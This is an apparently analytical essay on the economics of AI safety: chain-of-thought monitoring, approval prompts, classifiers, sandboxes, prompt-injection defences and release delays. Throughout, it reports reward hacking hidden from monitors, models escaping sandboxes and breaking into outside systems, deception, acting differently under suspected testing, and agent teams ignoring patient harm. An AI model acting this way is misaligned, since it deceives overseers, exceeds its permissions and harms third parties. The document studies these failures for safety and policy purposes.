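Suppose 990 testers and 10 criminals ask for the same attack program. Each tester would gain $50 from it, and each criminal would cause $10,000 of harm, mostly to people who are not the developer's customers. Blocking everyone prevents $100,000 of harm and costs the testers $49,500. If 90% of the testers verify themselves and no criminal gets through, the testers' loss falls to $4,950 plus the cost of the checks. Verification replaces most of the loss inherent in blocking with an administrative cost, which the developer can reduce by making the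 checks faster and less intrusive.

Accidental losses should shrink as engineers improve their methods, but inherent losses can grow as models become more capable. If next year's model writes an attack program worth $500 to a tester instead of $50, each tester who can't or won't get verified loses ten times as much.

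## Monitoring AI agents and limiting what they can do

Many customers now use AI models as agents that run commands, edit files and send messages on their own, sometimes for hours. When an agent deletes the wrong database, the customer using it usually suffers most, so customers have more reason to pay for a safeguard against such accidents than for a filter that stops a stranger from building a weapon. But safeguards can also slow an agent down or block its access to things it needs.

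### Why developers leave written reasoning alone

If a coding agent writes in its chain of thought that it will change the tests instead of fixing the program, a person or a second model can read this and stop the agent. A model's monitorability is how well an observer can tell what the model is doing from its reasoning and actions.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, measure two parts of monitorability in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A chain of thought can be legible and still leave out a necessary step. The researchers wrote a prompt that lets any capable language model score both, and several leading models scored highly on hard problems. They warn that this measures how models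 reason by default and can't replace tests of models that try to evade a monitor.

A developer who finds cheating in a model's chain of thought may want to penalise it, but the model can avoid the penalty and still cheat. Suppose a model solves a coding task honestly 60% of the time and can always pass the tests by cheating. Passing earns 1 point, and mentioning cheating in the chain of thought loses 1 point.

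| | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheating and mentioning it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

The penalty makes open cheating worse than honesty, but silent cheating still earns the most.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that were silent rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

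If those signs track the true number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. On the same scale, hacks the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the training was working well.

In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording. It may not have caused the extra hacking, because models can learn to hack more during training even without a penalty. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

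### What unpenalised reasoning costs

Developers who follow this policy of leaving reasoning alone give up some useful training methods. *SAVeR²*, for example, scores the chain of thought directly, so they can't use it in that form. Rewarding shorter reasoning would save computing but might also remove steps that a monitor needs. Developers also have to accept that some of the reasoning will be rambling, offensive or wrong, and they may not want customers to read it.

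OpenAI's policy is similar to Google's. It aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" directly on chains of thought, which leaves room for weak or indirect pressure. OpenAI also promises to publish monitorability results with its future leading reasoning models, as long as this monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. It has already added such results to its reports on several older models. The results make the policy easier to check, because outsiders can see whether a new model has become harder to monitor.

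OpenAI tested whether models can control their chains of thought in ways that make monitoring harder. Current reasoning models struggled to do so, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but models had less when they reasoned for longer. A developer might therefore be able to match a larger model's ability with a smaller model that reasons for longer and is easier to monitor.

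The price would be extra computing. As a rough rule,

computing per answer ∝ number of parameters × number of words written

If a model half the size of another has to write three times as much to solve the same problems, each answer takes 1.5 times as much computing, so the alignment tax is 50%. The customer also waits for the extra words. A company might accept this for an agent that can move money but not for one that suggests recipes.

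OpenAI concluded that models' control over their chain of thought is unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at present. As a reason for caution, Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more of this control than any other current model, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not exist yet.

### Asking a person to approve each action

A developer can also check what an agent does. Anthropic's Claude Code originally let the model read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. This let the user stop any harmful action if they read the request.

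Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting a job, so they were evidently more willing to object when asked about something larger. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests altogether.

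Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to measure how much protection the approvals gave. Each tester worked on a coding task, and partway through, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

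Anthropic's automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. People caught only 6 that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943, but the user would still have had to answer every request.

The testers had less to lose than most programmers because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. People probably take more care with their employer's data. Still, factory inspectors would recognise the decline over a session, because someone who has approved fifty harmless items in a row expects the next one to be harmless too.

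### Replacing most approvals with an automated check

The automated check, called auto mode, works much like the classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions such as reading files or editing code inside the project run without a check. A model examines the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

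| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial attempts to leak data missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager if it is meant to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting shared files when asked to tidy up. The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets more overeager actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

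Even a 0.4% error rate matters for an agent that takes many actions. If the classifier checks 200 harmless actions in a session and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

If a false alarm ended the session, more than half of such sessions would fail. Anthropic avoids most of these failures by telling the agent why it was blocked and letting it try another way, so a false alarm usually requires one more attempt. The system involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

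Anthropic also compared real-world sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Programmers who used auto mode at companies that had adopted it submitted about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code).

Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes at random, so auto mode may not have caused both differences. If it did, it would be a clear quality complement, because customers would get more work done with fewer accidents. But people who let an agent run unattended may be more experienced or may give it different jobs, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their quality. The comparison with manual approval also makes the check look better than a comparison with no check would, because someone who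 already skipped approvals gains protection from auto mode but hardly any speed.

Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for a programmer who carefully reads every command, and it still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode's check also uses extra computing, which Anthropic now pays for on several plans instead of charging customers.

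### Why a sandbox is worth more for a stronger agent

A developer can avoid many approvals by limiting what the agent can reach. A sandbox is an enclosed environment where the agent can work freely but can't touch anything outside without permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes two boundaries that the operating system enforces. The agent can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. Both boundaries are necessary because an agent with free network access could send private files elsewhere, and one with free file access could alter the system that restricts its network access.

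Anthropic reports that adding a sandbox to Claude Code cut requests for approval by 84%. A session that used to contain 60 requests would now contain about 10. Fewer requests save the user time and may make the remaining ones more useful, since the testers were more alert early in a session.

The expected cost of accidents is the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage it does. Better training can lower the chance, but a more capable agent with access to more systems can do more damage when something does go wrong. A sandbox limits the damage. Suppose a company can use a weak agent that drafts reports or a strong one that manages its servers, and that a sandbox costs 3 and limits the damage from any accident to 500:

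| | Value of the work | Chance of an accident | Damage without a sandbox | Net value without a sandbox | Net value with a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 10 | 5% | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| Strong agent | 100 | 2% | 10,000 | −100 | 87 |

The sandbox wastes 3 with the weak agent, but with the strong agent it turns an expected loss of 100 into a gain of 87. Without a sandbox, the company would keep the weak agent and earn 9, however good the strong one was at its job. The sandbox and the agent's capability are therefore complements in the economist's sense.

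Anthropic reports a similar experience. It says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access is now routine and makes its programmers more productive. It gives no figure for the productivity gain, some of which comes from better models. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but it expects to release equally capable models more widely as safeguards improve and other organisations strengthen their systems.

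The example assumes that the agent can do its work inside the sandbox. An agent that repairs a live database must be able to change it, and no sandbox can allow the repair and also block every harmful change. Sandboxing helps both safety and the product most when useful and dangerous actions need different kinds of access.

With isolation, each new tool may also need its own settings, and tools that need the network or the rest of the computer are hard to run. The version of Claude that runs code on Anthropic's website has no lasting workspace and can't see the user's files, so it can do little damage, but it also can't do as much work.

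Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, an agent for office workers, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the user's own. When the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine, where only the code that the agent executes still runs. It says this change had little effect on security. Limiting the agent this way can also make it harder to monitor, because companies' security software can't inspect activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect records afterwards, but they can't watch the activity live.

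### Instructions hidden in web pages and files

An agent that reads web pages, emails or files may come across instructions that someone hid there to redirect it. Customers want protection from these attacks, because a successful one could expose their data or make the agent spend their money.

Anthropic's defence in Claude Code has two parts. A small detector scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. The auto mode classifier then checks the agent's actions against what the user asked for. It doesn't receive the web pages or files, so instructions hidden there can't influence it directly.

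The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations either, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic included explanations and the contents of files, the classifier did worse on its test of overeager actions. But withholding this information leads to different mistakes. For example, if the agent cancels a job on a shared computer, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up. Anthropic therefore treats the classifier as a supplement to monitoring the chain of thought, which can catch a harmful intention before any action looks wrong. The classifier can catch a harmful action even when the reasoning behind it looks innocent.

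Anthropic hired a company called Trajectory Labs to test the defence on 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model that was not part of the comparison. Anthropic reports how often they succeeded:

| | With an automated check | With no such check |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The check used in OpenAI's coding product stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against the OpenAI model. For the Claude models, the check made almost no difference because hardly any attack worked without it, so most of their protection must have come from the models themselves. The result of zero in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it seems, since ten attempts at the same scenario are likely to turn out alike.

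OpenAI had released a new version of its check by the time Anthropic published the comparison. The test also left out safeguards that both companies build into their own browser tools. In another test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

The evaluation tested only attacks, so it doesn't show how many legitimate tasks the defence disrupts. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's own employees. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions when they used the product, but they may use it differently from other customers.

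A stricter design keeps untrusted text away from the agent that acts. One agent reads the web page and passes on only a few facts in a fixed form, such as a flight's price and departure time. A second agent books the flight without ever seeing instructions hidden on the page. Running the first agent takes extra computing, and the second misses anything that doesn't fit the form, such as a note that the airport will be closed. Anthropic also warns that the second agent may trust these facts too much because they came from another part of the same system.

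### Making one agent responsible for the whole job

Companies increasingly split a large job among several agents. This can go wrong even when each agent would behave well alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a project manager agent divided the job among eight programmer agents. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

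In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers set the goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis.

No program could meet both goals. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which costs

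(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents had to decide how much money to spend on saving lives. A program that stays within $1,000 can treat at most 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the cases.

Teams caught far fewer cases than single agents when they used the more capable models. The share caught was about 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1. However, teams of stronger models are not always less safe. In a second task, the agents built a program that recommends news articles and had to trade readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

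Srinivasan and colleagues tried many ways of closing the gap. Having agents review one another's work was unreliable, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was responsible for the safety of the whole system was also unreliable. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. Putting one programmer in charge of safety, with the power to change any part of the program, worked better. In the most reliable arrangement, the manager also wrote a safety document before dividing up the work and gave it to the programmers with their tasks.

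The researchers attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. They had a language model read the records of each run and note whether any agent tested the finished program, found that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team disappeared once they took these three behaviours into account:

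| Sepsis task | Extra cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Lead and document together | 32 points | 62% |

The lead seems to have worked by ensuring that an agent checked the whole program. The document hardly changed how often agents did this, but it apparently made them more cautious in their own parts of the job. That would explain why the lead and the document worked best together. The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the news task, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

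In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones than the single agent. For most of the other models, the initial difference between teams and single agents was smaller.

A factory manager would probably find the sepsis result familiar, since checking each part separately doesn't ensure that the assembled product works.

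The researchers designed the tasks so that greater safety came at the expense of the business goal. Closing a gap of 36 points means catching about 10 more of the 28 sepsis patients. If the number of false alarms stays the same, this costs 10 × $3,500 = $35,000, or $350 more per patient on average. The safety lead looks like an alignment tax only if treatment costs are considered alone. The ordinary team saved that money by sending sick people home to die, and a hospital that did so would face much larger failure costs.

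The researchers treated the single agent's choice as the right one, which a hospital might dispute. The two goals also conflicted in every task, so we can't tell from these tasks whether a safety lead would lower performance when the goals don't conflict. Many ordinary failures involve no such conflict. If eight agents build an online shop and nobody checks that the payment page works, the owner loses both safety and sales, and a lead who tests the whole shop could improve both.

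### A more capable model that left its sandbox less often

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and says that the model writes up to 30% faster than its predecessor at a lower price. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with results that can be checked. (Fable is the same model as Mythos with stronger safeguards against misuse.)

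*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model was better at finding security flaws but less likely to leave its sandbox in tests.

Capability and restraint can therefore rise together from one model to a later one. This is evidence that a more capable agent need not be harder to contain, but it doesn't show that training for restraint made the model more capable. Anthropic changed many things between versions, and Mythos 5.2 might have been even better at its work without the safety training. Progress also wasn't steady. Anthropic reports that the previous version, Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that an outside tester saw it use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity.

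Test results like these are harder to interpret if a model suspects that it is being tested, since it might behave well only because it thinks someone is watching. Suppose an older model left its sandbox in 40% of test scenarios and a newer one leaves it in 3%, but the newer one always stays inside when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in a share *s* of scenarios, its rate of leaving the sandbox in the others is

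3% / (1 − *s*)

If *s* is 50%, the rate is 6%, still far below the older model's 40%. If *s* is 92.5%, the rate is also 40%, so suspicion could explain the whole improvement.

Developers can investigate whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test by comparing scenarios where it mentions a test with those where it doesn't, or by making tests more realistic. The comparison works only if the model writes down its suspicions, so a developer who penalised such remarks would lose the evidence and might not change the behaviour.

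## Release testing, delay and who pays for failures

A developer that finds a worrying fault in testing has to choose between releasing the model anyway and delaying it. Delay is expensive because competitors usually overtake a leading model soon.

### What testing adds to the calendar

Some tests can run while a model is still training, but others have to come one after another. OpenAI moves each new model through three stages, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, the model works in an environment cut off from the internet. OpenAI's employees then use it for real work, where it can reach the company's source code and internal messages, before it is released to customers.

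Before employees can use a model this way, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitorability, partly by replaying records of past coding jobs to see how the new model behaves. Before the public release, it runs more tests, has an automated system attack the model, and reviews the alerts that came up while employees were using it. It also sends its most capable models to outside testers. If OpenAI retrains a model to fix a fault, it will probably have to repeat many of these tests, because retraining may have changed something else.

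How much a delay matters depends on how soon the model would have been overtaken:

share of the lead lost = length of the delay / time until a better model appears

A two-month delay takes away a twelfth of a model's time in the lead if it would have led for two years, but half if a rival will overtake it in four months. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes how fast OpenAI was releasing models. The company released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more models later that month, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October.

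Safety work had already slowed training that summer. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

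eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is probably too high. The 20% applies only to monitored inference, meaning the work of running a model as opposed to updating its parameters. If half of a cluster's computing goes to monitored inference, the monitoring adds about 10%.

A smaller incident stopped work again in September. An agent training on search tasks found and used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October to find the cause and add two independent barriers.

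### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

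The fault was closely tied to an improvement. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent agent finishes more long jobs, but it may also be more likely to look for a way round restrictions.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, but customers didn't get a new Astra model until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The safety report for that model, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated 17 November, so the delay was between about two and a half and seven weeks, depending on the planned October date.

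There is good reason to think the delay improved the product, because a customer whose agent lies about what it has finished, or opens an account it was told to leave alone, has received a defective product by his own standards. OpenAI shelved the model and so had one internal failure instead of many external ones, as a factory does when it scraps a bad batch.

But GPT-6.2 could be better than GPT-6.1 simply because OpenAI had more time for ordinary training. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-6.2 with a version that had the same extra time and computing but no extra work on deception. It would need to count finished tasks as well as deceptive or unauthorised actions, because a model can avoid all unauthorised actions by giving up early. Giving GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 the same sample of employees' jobs would be easier, but it would show only whether GPT-6.2 was better, not why.

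Even a clear improvement might not have repaid the developer for the delay. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a week more than the old one, so that a six-week delay costs $120 million. Customers will give the model 100 million long tasks, and the delay prevents a serious failure in one of every 10,000, or 10,000 failures. The developer breaks even only if each failure would have cost it $12,000. If a failure costs the customer $20,000 and the developer bears only $2,000 of that through refunds and lost business, the developer loses $100 million by delaying. The customers avoid $180 million of losses, less whatever they lose by waiting for the new model.

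### Letting outsiders look

A developer that decides alone when a model is ready has a reason to be lenient. Developers have therefore begun to give outside assessors more access. OpenAI has supported independent testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, with outside teams choosing their own methods. For GPT-5, these teams examined areas including deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and hacking. Such testing can reveal faults in a model, but not whether the company is monitoring its own agents properly.

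Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", which presumably keep assessors from moving straight into jobs at OpenAI. The prospect of such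 a job might otherwise make an assessor more lenient.

These arrangements are stronger than the old audits in Gujarat because the public can read what the assessors find. But the company still chooses its own assessors, as the plants in Gujarat did, so the assessors have the same reason to be lenient. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI supports two relevant Californian bills. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would set rules on auditors' registration and independence.

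The White House has set deadlines too. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, September). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will hire auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

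It is too early to know how any of this affects quality. Assessors might find faults that the developer would have missed, or they might find the same faults a week later and delay the release. A useful first measure would be the number of serious faults that assessors found before release and the company's own tests missed. A better test would be to assign extra assessment to some releases at random and compare later incidents, as economists did with inspections in California. But companies release so few leading models that this would take years.

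### Who bore the costs of the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models ran with reduced safeguards so the company could measure their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

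日本時事新聞 reports that agents that were supposed to be separate exchanged messages by writing files to a service that OpenAI used to fetch software components, and that they reached the internet through the same service. The service became unstable and stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day.

The usual scheme for quality costs doesn't fit this case well, because a factory's product normally can't hurt outsiders before delivery. OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in. The model harmed outsiders during an in-house test meant to make models safer, and release testing can't prevent that kind of failure.

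In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

| | Cost to OpenAI | Cost to its customers | Cost to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
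| Medicare portal, June | Damage to its reputation, and the prospect of stricter Australian rules | Little or none | The Australian government's response |
| Hugging Face, July | An investigation, rebuilt research systems, paused training, more monitoring and a lawsuit | Probably later models | Hugging Face's investigation and repairs |
| Outside chatbot, September | Eleven days without training its most capable models | Perhaps later models | Almost nothing |

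OpenAI's losses in the July case were probably large, but it accepted many of them voluntarily. The harm to Hugging Face did not force OpenAI to pause training, and a company under more commercial pressure might have repaired the one faulty service and carried on. The September incident harmed outsiders much less, partly because the monitoring that OpenAI added after July caught it quickly.

A break-in also does more harm when the victim is told late, because an organisation that doesn't know about it can't change its passwords or check what the intruder took. Lehane says OpenAI supports requiring developers to give prompt written notice when their models get past another organisation's security and materially access, alter or destroy its protected systems or confidential information. Sending a notice costs a developer very little, apart from the claims that may follow.

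### Making the developer pay

Liability law can move the cost of a failure from the victim to the developer. California is attempting something like this. It sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

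That is an argument about fault. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947. A company is at fault for leaving out a precaution when

cost of the precaution < chance of the harm × size of the harm

where the chance is the part that the precaution would have removed. Suppose better isolation costs $5 million a year and makes a $400 million break-in 2 percentage points less likely. It saves $8 million on average, so a company that leaves it out is negligent.

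Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. It would still buy the isolation, because $5 million is less than $8 million. The two rules differ where a court can't tell what the company should have done. An outsider can check whether a network had a barrier, but can hardly judge whether tired engineers read their alerts properly or whether a risky test was worth running. A strictly liable company has a reason to weigh these things itself, because it will pay for any harm that results.

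One objection to strict liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. If a company is worth $100 billion and has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, but its expected payment is only $100 million. Liability therefore gives it about a hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent such a disaster. Compulsory insurance would raise the sum available, though probably not to $10 trillion.

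Developers also point out that AI benefits outsiders as well as harming them. If a company pays for every harm but can't charge for every benefit, it may hold back a model that would have done more good than damage. And a customer who knows the developer will pay may take less care with an agent's permissions. Courts can reduce the award when the victim or the user was careless, but then they have to judge fault after all.

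Strict liability could also discourage openness. 日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication and that the company also looks for such incidents itself. If companies automatically had to pay for each incident they disclosed, they would have a reason to look less hard. Requiring them to report incidents, and penalizing them more for hiding an incident than for causing one, would weaken this effect.

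It also matters which company the law holds responsible. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use and sells it. In the model, weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist can make the final product less safe, presumably because the developer leaves more of the safety work to the specialist. Stronger, well-placed rules can help. A liability law that covered only the hospital or bank using an agent, and not the company that trained it, might make the agent less safe for the same reason.

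### Whether buyers reward safety

Developers would need less legal pressure if customers paid more for safer models. Lehane says they will, writing that safeguards are "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption" and that a technical lead will matter little if people don't trust the technology enough to use it. Anthropic's executives make the same argument, and neither they nor Lehane offer sales figures.

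A developer could measure what buyers will pay for fewer serious failures by offering two versions of a model with equal ability but different prices and failure records. Actual prices are much weaker evidence because the models being compared may also differ in ability. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI charges three times as much for GPT-6 Rosalind, a life sciences model available only to vetted users, as for its predecessor, but customers may be paying for better performance in biology.

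In the clearest cases of customers changing suppliers, they left because safeguards had stopped legitimate work. Hugging Face's security team and the engineer who was looking for flaws in his own product both moved to open-weight models for this reason. These are only two cases, and both involved filters against misuse, which protect people other than the customer. They don't show that customers would leave a supplier because its agents lied less.

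Customers have little reason to pay for some of the most expensive safeguards. For example, monitoring an unreleased model during training mostly protects outsiders such as Hugging Face. eWeek reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, customers won't pay directly for this monitoring. If so, the monitoring will reduce OpenAI's profits unless it prevents failures that would have cost the company more.

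Buyers who care about safety may be unable to tell which models are safer. Suppose a safer model is worth $110 to a customer and a less safe one $90, and half the models on sale are of each kind. A customer who can't tell them apart will pay $100 for either, so a developer that spends $15 per customer on safety can't charge more for it. With a report that customers trust, the developer could charge $20 more than its less safe rival, leaving $5 after the cost of the safety work. Outside assessors might therefore make safety profitable even if they never find a fault that the developer missed, but only if their reports let customers compare models from different companies.

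When OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, customers could see that they were not getting a promised improvement, but they could not see the failures they had been spared. 新浪网's *OpenAI推迟模型发布 凸显人工智能安全的竞争成本* (2026) describes the delay as a sign that safety puts laboratories at a competitive disadvantage and that the gap is growing between the models they can build and those they can safely release.

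### How competition can use up a safety improvement

Competition may also change what a company does with safer technology. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a simplified race in which they could develop a technology safely or take risks to go faster. Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their general attitude to risk alone did not explain this. The experiment shows that people may take risks because of their position in a race, though it can't show how the directors of a large company would behave.

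Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a mathematical model of such a race in 2022. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the model with a puzzle. In the puzzle, researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company learns to use the method, yet the systems that companies release some years later are as risky as before.

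Risk compensation means taking more risk when an activity becomes safer. For example, a cyclist with a helmet may ride a little faster. The added risk usually offsets only part of the safety benefit. When companies race each other, each also gains by outperforming its rival, so competition can lead them to take enough risk to offset all of it.

A simplified version shows how this happens. Two identical companies, A and B, choose how much performance to aim for, *p*_A and *p*_B. Each unit of performance adds *k* to the chance of a disaster, so the total risk is

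*R* = *k* × (*p*_A + *p*_B)

If there is no disaster, one company wins a prize worth 1, and A's chance of being the winner is its share of the total performance. If there is a disaster, nobody wins and each company loses a further *D*. A can therefore expect

(1 − *R*) × *p*_A / (*p*_A + *p*_B) − *R* × *D*

More performance gives A a better chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely. A does best where the two effects balance, which is where

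*p*_B / (*p*_A + *p*_B)² = *k* × (1 + *D*)

B faces the same problem, so both choose the same performance, *p* = 1 / [4*k*(1 + *D*)]. Putting this into the formula for total risk gives

*R* = 2*kp* = 1 / [2(1 + *D*)]

The *k* cancels out. If a safety breakthrough halves the danger of each unit of performance, both companies choose twice as much performance, and the total risk doesn't change.

This continues until the companies can't raise performance any further, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Suppose a disaster costs each company four times the value of the prize and the boundary is at 20 units:

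| Risk added by each unit of performance | Performance each company chooses | Total risk | Total risk if both had stayed at 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.25% | 20 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 4% | 1% |

The first two improvements don't reduce risk at all. The last one does, because neither company can go beyond 20 units.

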